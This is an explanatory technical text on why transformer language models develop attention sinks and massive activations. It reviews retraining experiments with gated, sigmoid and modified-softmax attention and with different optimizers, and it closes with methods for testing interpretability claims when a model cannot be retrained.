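In most large transformers, many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The same token usually has massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers disagree about whether sinks and massive activations are useful or just by-products of transformer design and training. They have retrained models under many conditions to find out, so this is a good case for applying the tests in order.

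### What the two structures look like

Kaul and colleagues measured attention in GPT-2 Medium on ordinary web text. The first token received 52% of all attention. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, the figure was almost 80%, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

To compare models, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, averaged the attention that each head gives to the first token over a text of $T$ tokens:

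$$\alpha = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}$$

Here $A_{i,1}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token 1. They counted a head as having a sink if $\alpha$ was above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% in GPT-2 XL had a sink. A percentage of sink heads is hard to interpret without the threshold, which differs between studies. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and counted 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

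The sink hardly depends on what the text means. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B random tokens, 91% of heads still had a sink. When they repeated a single token throughout the text, the sink disappeared in Llama and Mistral models but remained in 62% of GPT-2 XL's heads. In Llama, identical tokens end up with identical vectors and share the attention, whereas GPT-2's position vectors still distinguish the first token from the rest.

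*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and reported activations up to 100,000 times larger than others in the same model. In Llama 2 7B, they occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly the same regardless of the text.

Massive activations appear suddenly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them in Llama 2 7B to the MLP of the second layer. The values then persist in the residual stream until the MLP of the 31st of 32 layers adds values of about the same size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge in a single layer.

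Outlier dimensions are related to massive activations but separate from them, since they can have large values on nearly every token. The same coordinate can show both patterns. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that in Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most others.

### Why a softmax head needs somewhere to put its attention

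For each token, an attention head gives every visible token $j$ a score $s_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors $v_j$:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Attention weights are always positive and add up to one. A head that responds to apostrophes therefore has to attend to something even when the text has none. It can still output almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

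Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 tokens, where the first has a score of 10 and the others have a score of 0. The first token then gets a weight of $22{,}026/(22{,}026+999) \approx 0.96$. If its value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the output has a length of at most about 0.14, so the head has very little effect.

Barbero and colleagues describe a real head that behaves like this, in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the token that marks the start of the text, which has the shortest value vector. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than average. Its keys, the vectors that determine its attention scores, were also short, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so the first token still scored high.

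The first token is a convenient place for a sink because it is the only one that all tokens can attend to. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Kaul and colleagues trained a model in which every token could attend to the first ten tokens. One of the ten still dominated attention, but the first was no more likely to do so than any of the other nine.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks make a sink unavoidable. In its task, each sequence has a start token without content, one trigger token at a random position, and other tokens with random content. The network has to output the average content so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else. In a one-layer softmax network, as the error approaches zero, the attention to the start token from every position except the trigger approaches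 one.

The proof is by contradiction. If a fixed share of the attention went to ordinary tokens at a position where the output must be zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the network could not output their content at the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also constructed a network with ReLU attention that solves the task with no attention to the start token. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to add up to one.

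The theorem covers networks made only of attention layers. In a full transformer, an MLP could in principle cancel a head's unwanted output, so the proof explains why sinks are likely in language models but does not show that they are inevitable.

### How a massive activation produces a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the usual route from massive activations to sinks. For an affected token, the output of the early MLP at a massive coordinate $k$ is approximately

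$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a direction that nearly all massive coordinates share. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output at all these coordinates together. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether this happens.

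The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same matrices to it in every text. These matrices turn its vector towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens in the first position, 31,887 developed massive activations. In the seven models they tested, the exceptions were mostly rare characters whose input vectors had barely changed from their random starting values.

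Normalization then makes different tokens look alike. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, where two are 3,000 and 1,000 and the rest are about 1. Its root mean square is about 49, so after normalization the values are about 61, 20 and 0.02. Any other token with the same two large values gets almost the same vector and so almost the same key. Heads can learn to produce queries that match this key whenever their output isn't needed.

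### Untrained networks and new training settings

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, so they are not present in the random starting weights. They did not appear when models were trained for the same number of steps on too little text.

The sink measure can mislead on short texts. If a network spreads its attention evenly, token $i$ gives $1/i$ of its attention to the first token. Over 64 tokens, the length that Gu and colleagues used, this averages 0.07, well below the threshold of 0.3. Over nine tokens it averages 0.31, so every head would seem to have a sink. Running a random network on texts of the same length would reveal this analysis artifact.

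Sinks occur in models from many developers, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama and Mistral, so they do not depend on one particular seed. But the coordinates of massive activations differ from model to model. Nothing in the task or architecture distinguishes coordinate 1415 from coordinate 1416, so which coordinates have them presumably depends on the random starting weights.

Training settings change how many heads have sinks. In the small models, lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, while batch size had no effect. Weight decay had a large effect:

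| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Turning off weight decay lowered the share of sink heads from 46.0% to 33.8%, but raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. Perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4. Sun and colleagues regard a high share of sinks as a sign that training is going well. The small models do not fit this view, because those with a weight decay of 0.5 had both far more sinks and a higher loss than those without weight decay.

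The optimizer's effect on sinks is less clear. With ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam, the version of Adam with rotated axes, reduced how often the first token got the most attention from 53% to 42% of cases in a GPT-2-style model, but made almost no difference in a Llama-style model. The SGD runs by Kaul and colleagues cannot settle this because they all used an altered softmax that removes sinks by itself.

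### Moving the first token and the window

A sink's position depends on how engineers arrange the training text. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training window with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, the sink moved to that token.

Barbero and colleagues varied how they packed documents into windows, whether tokens could attend to earlier documents, and whether every window began with a special start token. When they tested each model on text arranged as in its training, the share of sink heads ranged from 28% to 91%, while the loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70. These choices affected how common sinks were, but sinks formed under every scheme.

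They also trained models with 120 million parameters on windows of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token windows had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer windows had more, at similar losses. But in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the share rose only from 42% with 256-token windows to 46% with 4,096-token windows. Both results could be right if the effect of window length levels off at a few hundred tokens in large models.

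Sun, Canziani and colleagues then kept the long windows but counted only predictions from position 1,024 onward towards the loss. The share of sink heads fell from 46% to 13%, with perplexity still at 10.1. With a cut-off of 2,048, the share fell to 1.2% and perplexity rose to 10.6. They conclude that sinks mainly help a model predict from nearby text, by letting it ignore distant tokens.

### Replacing softmax or adding a gate

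If sinks form because a head's attention weights must add up to one, they should disappear when the weights can add up to less. Several groups tested this by training new models.

| Change | Size of model | Sink without and with the change | Loss or perplexity without and with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid without normalization | 60 million | 18.2% and 0.4% of heads | Loss 3.73 and 3.70 |
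| Sigmoid without normalization | 1 billion | 45.1% and 2.5% of heads | Loss 3.07 and 3.10 |
| Extra 1 in the softmax denominator | 130 million | First token gets the most attention in 53% and 2% of cases | Perplexity 22.9 and 22.7 |
| Learned extra key with a value of zero | 60 million | 18.2% and 0.0% of heads | Loss 3.73 and 3.72 |
| Gate on each head's output | 15 billion | 46.7% and 4.8% of attention | Perplexity 6.03 and 5.76 |

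Gu and colleagues ran the sigmoid experiments. A sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so all the weights can be small. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, sinks returned in 30% of heads and the loss was 3.74. Sinks therefore depend on normalization, not on the exponential function in softmax.

Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of softmax:

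$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

This works like adding an invisible token with a score of 0 and a value of zero. If 1,000 tokens all have a score of −10, their weights add up to only 0.04. In the GPT-2-style model, the change also reduced the largest activation on the first token, averaged over layers, from about 7,000 to 1,100. On the other tokens, the largest activation fell only from 1,015 to 968, so the large values there evidently have another cause.

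The extra key in the experiment by Gu and colleagues took over the first token's role and became a sink in 73% of heads. But when they gave it a fixed value vector with a large norm instead of a zero vector, only 1.5% of heads used it as a sink, and 26% used the first token again. This is strong evidence that heads use a sink because it adds almost nothing to their output.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by gate values between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The gate lowered the average maximum activation from 1,053 to 94 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads instead lowered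 perplexity less, to 5.95.

Only part of the improvement came from removing sinks. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer switch a head off, 45.1% of attention still went to the first token. Yet perplexity fell to 5.90, about half of the full improvement. They attribute this gain to the extra nonlinearity.

A gate can replace a sink only if it responds to the text. In the 7-billion-parameter models, gates with fixed values left sinks in 41 to 44% of heads. Gates that depended on the current residual stream, with a separate value for each coordinate, lowered this to 4.5%, at a perplexity of 10.0 compared with 10.1.

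Image transformers have a similar problem. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that these models use some uninformative parts of the image to store attention. They added learned tokens called registers, which don't represent any part of the image and can take over this role. Kaul and colleagues point out that the extra 1 in their denominator is equivalent to a register with a score of 0 for every query. In the closest test in language models, Gu and colleagues placed a learned token before the text. This removed the sink from the first real token, with a loss of 3.72 compared with 3.73 without it, but the learned token itself had massive activations.

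Some developers have already released large models with such changes. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS has learned sinks built into its attention. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that real tokens in GPT-OSS have neither attention sinks nor massive activations, though some outlier dimensions remain. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and it has weaker sinks than the other models in that comparison and a largest activation of only 38.5.

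### Removing one structure without the other

If sinks required massive activations, removing the activations would remove the sinks too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model in which each occurs without the other. One version uses sandwich normalization, which adds a second normalization to each block's output. Another uses DynamicTanh, which replaces normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately.

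| Version | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalization | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Gate that depends on the current state | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |

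Three of these versions kept their sinks with much smaller activations. The version that ignored errors on early tokens lost most of its sinks while its largest activation grew tenfold. When Qiu and colleagues put the gate on the value vectors, the average maximum activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports worse results from removing normalization, in models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. With DynamicTanh, training diverged at the usual learning rate. At the best rate found, the loss was 2.22 compared with 1.96, making perplexity almost 30% higher. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no such drop in performance, so the result may depend on details of the training recipe.

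The same researchers tried keeping normalization and capping the residual stream's values throughout training. A cap of 1,000 raised the loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970, and a cap of 100 made training diverge. But in a model with gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. Large activations seem to matter much more when the network has no other way to switch off its attention heads.

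### Removing a sink from a finished model

Ablation makes both structures look essential. Barbero and colleagues trained a model on windows that all began with the special start token, then tested it on text without that token. The share of sink heads fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

Another of their models, trained without a fixed start token, had a loss of 2.70 on text without one. The task therefore does not require the start token, although the first model had come to depend on it. The model trained without it still had sinks, on whatever token came first, so it does not show, as the sigmoid and gated models do, that a model can work without sinks.

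Massive activations show the same contrast. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that reducing them in a trained model often makes its output nearly random, and Sun, Chen and colleagues call them "indispensable". But a model trained with a gate never develops them and predicts at least as well. If zeroing the values damages the model but replacing them with their average does not, the network is using them as constants that carry no information about the text.

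### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks switch heads off, and they propose why a deep network needs this. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors nearly identical. Suppose each layer moves every token's vector a tenth of the way towards the average. After 126 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 405B, the differences between tokens shrink to about two millionths of their original size. If 80% of the heads are switched off and each layer moves the vectors only a fiftieth of the way, about 8% of the differences remain. The shrinkage compounds with each layer, so the danger grows with depth, though this example exaggerates it because real layers also add new information.

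They also proved an upper limit on how much a change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The limit is a sum over all the paths between the two tokens through the layers, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. A sink makes most of these weights small. The theory predicts more sinks in larger models and with longer context windows, and they found both.

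The evidence from model size is weaker than it looks, because the Llama 3.1 models differ in width and number of heads as well as depth. When Gu and colleagues compared five families of models, only Pythia had clearly more sinks at larger sizes. The experiment with the altered loss is also hard to reconcile with the theory. A model that has to predict only from long contexts should be most at risk of over-mixing, but these models had the fewest sinks.

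To test this more directly, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread. It spread much more when they removed the start token. But their own experiment showed that removing this token can badly damage a model, so the wider spread may result from that damage. A fairer test would compare an ordinary model with a gated one of equal loss, using each as its developers trained it.

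Gated models offer some indirect support for the theory. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the gate averaged only 0.12, so a network that can turn down its heads directly does so most of the time. This fits the idea that networks need to limit mixing, but it isn't conclusive, because the network could compensate for a small gate with larger value vectors.

Barbero and colleagues go further and suggest that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. Results from gated models count against this. After Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context ability, while the ordinary model scored 31.7. A network may need some way to limit mixing over long texts, but it does not have to use a sink.

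### A verdict for each claim

Much of the dispute comes from conflating different claims. Sinks can be both a by-product of softmax and useful, because softmax creates the problem that sinks solve. In an ordinary transformer, a sink is a learned computation, since the network uses it to switch heads off. Its form comes mainly from the architecture, but its position and strength also depend on the training procedure.

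| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The sink has to be on a particular token | False. Its position depends on how engineers arrange the training text. | A sink that stays on the same token when they move or replace the first one |
| Particular coordinates have to hold the massive activations | Almost certainly false. The choice is probably an accident of the starting weights. | The same coordinates in models trained from many unrelated seeds |
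| Sinks need massive activations | False. Models with other normalization keep their sinks without them. | A hidden equivalent of massive activations in those models, such as very large weights |
| Adam causes sinks | Unproven. Rotating Adam's axes weakens sinks in one architecture and barely affects them in another. | A model trained with SGD and ordinary softmax that matches Adam's loss and has no sinks |
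| Language modelling requires sinks | False for models of up to 15 billion parameters. | A growing loss in larger models without sinks, of which the slightly higher loss at 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention could be an early sign |
| Heads need some way to contribute almost nothing | Very likely. When researchers provide another way, sinks mostly disappear. | An equally good softmax model with no sinks, gates or extra keys, whose heads all contribute on every token |
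| The purpose of switching heads off is to prevent over-mixing | Plausible but unsettled. | A gated model in which changes to one token spread much further than in an ordinary model of equal loss, without harming its predictions |

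## What to do when the model cannot be retrained

Researchers resolved much of the dispute over attention sinks by training models with up to 15 billion parameters under many conditions. Few interpretability researchers can afford to do this. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about $8.4\times10^{22}$ operations. Researchers who cannot retrain a model can get part of the missing evidence with much less computation by using released models, small replicas, continued training and public checkpoints.

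### Comparing models that others have trained

An interpreter who suspects the optimizer can look for the structure in released models trained with different optimizers. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), developers of open frontier mixture-of-experts models who have published their recipes since 2025 mainly use Muon. Its examples are GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers used AdamW, so those two models make a natural pair. They still differ in much besides the optimizer:

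- Their developers used different training text and different tokenizers.
- Kimi K2 is sparser, meaning that each token passes through a smaller share of its experts.
- Kimi K2's developers also limited its attention scores. Su (2025), in *QK-Clip*, explains that these scores grew out of control when the developers scaled Muon past 100 billion parameters. A difference in attention sinks could come from this limit.

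Such differences can have large effects. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 released checkpoints from eight families. The largest activation was 132 in a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters and 696,320 in a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion. Within the Qwen3 family, it was 1,512 in a mixture-of-experts model and 35,328 in an ordinary model of similar size. In Ling-mini, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Chen and colleagues did not compare optimizers, and they warn that none of their comparisons is causal. Given this much variation, even a tenfold difference between one Muon family and one AdamW family would be weak evidence about the optimizer.

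It is also best to measure every model the same way. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found no massive activations on real tokens in GPT-OSS, but Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in its 20-billion-parameter version, on a token whose median value was about 6. The studies may have used different texts or versions of the model.

A more specific problem is that models "trained with Muon" usually still have embeddings trained with AdamW. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

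| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, a single normalization scale and extra matrices next to the embeddings | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Switching from Adam to Muon in the usual way lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Someone who found outliers in released models trained with each optimizer could therefore wrongly conclude that Adam has little to do with them. Architecture also mattered, since excess kurtosis was still 67 with only one of the two architectural changes and 703 with only the other. Park and colleagues have published their checkpoints, which are better for studying outliers than two unrelated model families.

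Released families are most useful for checking a prediction from a controlled experiment. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* describes two models with 561 million parameters, one trained with Muon and one with Adam, which its researchers tuned to similar benchmark scores. The Muon model's attention matrices had a notably higher stable rank, which is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

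where the $\sigma_i$ are a matrix's singular values. An interpreter can calculate this from released weights without running the model. If three Muon families all had a higher stable rank than three AdamW families, the chance of that ordering arising at random would be 1 in 20. Each family should count once, however many models it contains. Even then, some other habit that Muon's users share could be responsible.

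A measurement can also mean different things in models trained with different optimizers. *Beyond Outliers* reports on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with six optimizers. Kurtosis did not predict which models would lose the most performance when researchers reduced their numerical precision.

Comparing released models can refute a claim that every large transformer has a particular structure, but it can rarely show why one model family has that structure and another does not.

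### Small replicas

Researchers can train a small replica with the original model's recipe, in the hope that the same structure will form. They can then change one setting at a time, as was done in models with 12 million parameters to test the Adam optimizer's role in outliers. Such an experiment supports a causal claim about the replica, but whether the claim extends to the original depends on how alike the two structures are.

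In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied a replica with 51 million parameters. They enlarged either the largest coordinate of a vector in the replica or its top 16 coordinates together, adding the same amount to the vector's root mean square each time, and then resumed training. Training removed 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other, which suggests that it regulates the vector's overall size more than any particular coordinate.

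But the replica had many large coordinates of similar size, whereas in Pythia-410m a few eventually stood apart from the rest. When McClendon and colleagues sorted Pythia-410m's coordinates by size, the largest ratio between neighbours grew from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. They warn that their conclusion may not hold for models with such a gap. *S2D* likewise reports that outliers become more severe with larger models and longer AdamW training, so a small, briefly trained replica may lack the structure or have only a mild version of it.

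A setting's effect can reverse with scale. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters and then fine-tuned them. With little pretraining data, Muon models learned the new task with less forgetting than AdamW models did. With enough data, AdamW models did better, although Muon always had the lower pretraining loss. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice, Muon would therefore have done better in the smallest models and AdamW in the largest.

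Li and colleagues found a matching reversal in the models' outputs. They measured how far the score $s$ of the correct next token lies above the others:

$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}(s_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{standard deviation}(s_{\text{wrong}})}$$

A higher ratio makes a prediction harder to disturb. The ratio was higher with Muon when there was little data and higher with AdamW when there was a lot. For a single training step in a simple linear memory, plain gradient descent provably gains on Muon by this measure as the number of facts per dimension grows. A mechanism that predicts a trend justifies extrapolating it better than a line fitted to a few points does.

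Extrapolation can still fail. A line through the results for Li and colleagues' smallest and largest models on a log-log plot puts the crossover for a 1.2-billion-parameter model at about 4.5 tokens per parameter. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained models of that size on about 160 tokens per parameter. Someone relying on the line would have expected AdamW to win. But after fine-tuning, the models pretrained with Muon averaged 24.7 or 27.6 on six benchmarks, depending on the fine-tuning optimizer, and those pretrained with AdamW averaged about 22. The studies used different data and measured different outcomes, so they may both be right.

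An interpreter should use replicas of at least three sizes and vary the amount of training data separately. If the effect shrinks or changes sign as the replicas grow, the replicas cannot support a claim about the original model.

### Changing a setting partway through training

An interpreter with a released checkpoint can test a suspected setting the same way as a changed loss, by resuming training with and without the change. McClendon and colleagues did this in their replica, starting near the point where its activations were largest. Without weight decay, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. Because the runs shared the same earlier training, the comparison is good evidence that weight decay caused the fall.

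If the structure remains after the change, the result is much harder to interpret. The original setting may still have created the structure, which could persist either because nothing removes it or because later layers now depend on it. When McClendon and colleagues ablated the largest coordinate and resumed training, the network rebuilt it.

The structure may also fade too slowly to notice. At the end of Kimi K2's training, the learning rate was 0.00002 and the weight decay was 0.1. At these settings, a weight with no gradient shrinks by two millionths of its size per step, so it would lose 0.2% in 1,000 steps and take about 350,000 steps to halve.

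The researchers who trained the 12-million-parameter models guessed that outliers would survive a switch from Adam to SGD. Measurements by McClendon and colleagues suggest that this depends on weight decay. Let $w$ be the weights that write to one coordinate of the residual stream, and $g_w$ their gradient. The gradient makes them grow, relative to their size, at a rate proportional to

$$G = -\frac{\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

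With plain gradient steps, the weights grow if $G$ is greater than the weight decay and shrink if it is smaller. For the large coordinates in Pythia, $G$ was about 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01, but Adam's rescaling raised it above 0.01. Under SGD with the same weight decay, the outliers should begin to shrink, although the gradient might grow stronger as they shrink. Without weight decay, they could well persist. Switching to SGD both with and without weight decay would test these predictions.

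Researchers have switched between Muon and AdamW partway through training, mostly to improve performance. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports runs that switched from Muon to AdamW after 10,000 to 14,000 of 15,000 steps. All of them reached a lower loss than staying with Muon at a fixed learning rate. Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining with various mixtures of the two optimizers. Keeping the original optimizer seemed to help when all runs used the same learning rate, but the advantage disappeared when each run used its own best rate.

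Fine-tuning results are less consistent. In the 561-million-parameter experiment, changing the optimizer worsened perplexity even with tuned learning rates, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it did not consistently lower benchmark scores. They did find that models forgot less of their pretraining when the optimizer stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that models pretrained extensively with Muon tended to forget more, regardless of the fine-tuning optimizer.

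These results concern loss, forgetting and test scores. Finding out which internal structures survive a switch would require measuring them at regular intervals afterwards. Trying to reduce a structure directly can be more informative than removing its suspected cause. *S2D* reports that adding a decay step aimed at outliers during fine-tuning reduced them while maintaining accuracy, so those models evidently did not need outliers of the original size.

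### Public checkpoints

Some developers release suites of models for research on training. Biderman and colleagues point to Pythia, a set of BERT models by Thibault Sellam and colleagues, and the Hubble models. Public checkpoints also exist for models trained with Muon. *MuonAll* (2025) mentions Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens.

| Resource | What it offers | What it leaves fixed or mixed together |
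|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 checkpoints per model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the same data order | Optimizer and tokenizer |
| PolyPythias | Nine more seeds for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters | Optimizer and tokenizer |
| MultiBERTs, by Sellam and colleagues | 25 seeds of BERT, with intermediate checkpoints for five | Optimizer, tokenizer and size |
| Hubble | Pairs of models with and without certain passages in their training text | Optimizer and tokenizer |
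| OLMo | Training text and code as well as checkpoints | Successive versions differ in several settings at once |
| Moonlight | Intermediate checkpoints from a run with Muon | It has no public AdamW twin of the same size and training length |
| Models by Park and colleagues | A 1.4-billion-parameter model without outliers, trained on a trillion tokens | Its optimizer and architecture both differ from the usual ones |

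Researchers can use these resources to answer some questions without training a model. McClendon and colleagues compared three seeds of Pythia-410m and found that no two shared any of their three largest coordinates on the sink token. These were 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first model, the three had become the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Which coordinates become the largest is therefore an accident of the training run.

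If a released checkpoint lacks the optimizer's averages, both branches of a resumed run have to start without them. Any disturbance that both branches show in the first few hundred steps is then probably due to the restart.

### One plan for a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher studies a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW on 2 trillion tokens. One coordinate of its residual stream seems to record whether the text is inside quotation marks. The researcher can use 1% of the original training compute, or $8.4\times10^{20}$ operations. It makes sense to start with tests that need little compute and could end the inquiry.

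| Test, in order | Share of budget | Result that would stop the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on 20 random networks and 20 random rotations of the activations | 0.3% | Random networks or rotated activations score as well as the original |
| Replace the coordinate's value with its average, and with values from other passages | Under 1% | The model still closes quotations correctly, even when the interpreter alters similar coordinates too |
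| Look for the signal in several seeds of a public suite | Under 1% | It appears in no other model, so the claim can cover only this one |
| Train 12 replicas with 160 million parameters, using AdamW or OrthoAdam, a single or per-coordinate normalization scale, and three seeds | 4% | The ordinary replicas lack the signal, so they cannot test its cause |
| Train four replicas with 600 million parameters, one for each combination of settings | 21% | The optimizer's effect shrinks or reverses |
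| Resume the original from an early checkpoint with each optimizer, for 5 billion tokens | 50% | No checkpoint exists from before the signal formed |

The remaining quarter or so of the budget is for tuning learning rates. If the interpreter only wants to monitor quotations in this model, the ablation is the only part of the plan they need.

The replicas have to distinguish the optimizer's effect on the signal from its effect on the signal's alignment with one coordinate. If the signal remains readable in replicas trained with OrthoAdam but no longer lies on one coordinate, its alignment is a training artifact, though the signal itself may still be a learned computation. If the signal disappears even though the loss is equal, the optimizer affects whether the network learns it.

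### Wording a partly tested claim

Suppose the developers released no early checkpoint, so the interpreter has to stop after the larger replicas. A suitable report might read:

Changing coordinate 700 changes whether this model closes a quotation. Twenty random networks and twenty random rotations all gave lower scores. In replicas with 160 and 600 million parameters, the quotation signal formed with both optimizers, but only AdamW aligned it with a single coordinate. This alignment is a training artifact in the replicas and probably in the full model. The tokenizer, context window and weight decay remain untested.

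An intervention showed that the full model uses the coordinate, so the report claims this. It qualifies its claim about the alignment's origin in that model with "probably", because the evidence comes from smaller models. If a probe were the only test, the report should say that quotation marks are "readable from" the coordinate.

The evidence needed also depends on how many models the claim covers. "Coordinate 700 tracks quotations" describes one trained model, but "Models of this kind keep a quotation signal in the residual stream" covers many, so it has to be tested on models trained from other seeds. Even finding the signal in all of three replicas is compatible with it forming in only 37% of training runs.

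Biderman and colleagues criticize papers that study mostly English models but draw conclusions about "language models". Similarly, researchers who study only models trained with AdamW should name AdamW in their conclusions unless someone has tested the result with another optimizer.

An untested setting should stay on the list even if it seems an unlikely cause. If the interpreter calls the context window unlikely, they should explain why, for example because the signal always ends at the closing quotation mark, hundreds of tokens before the window ends.
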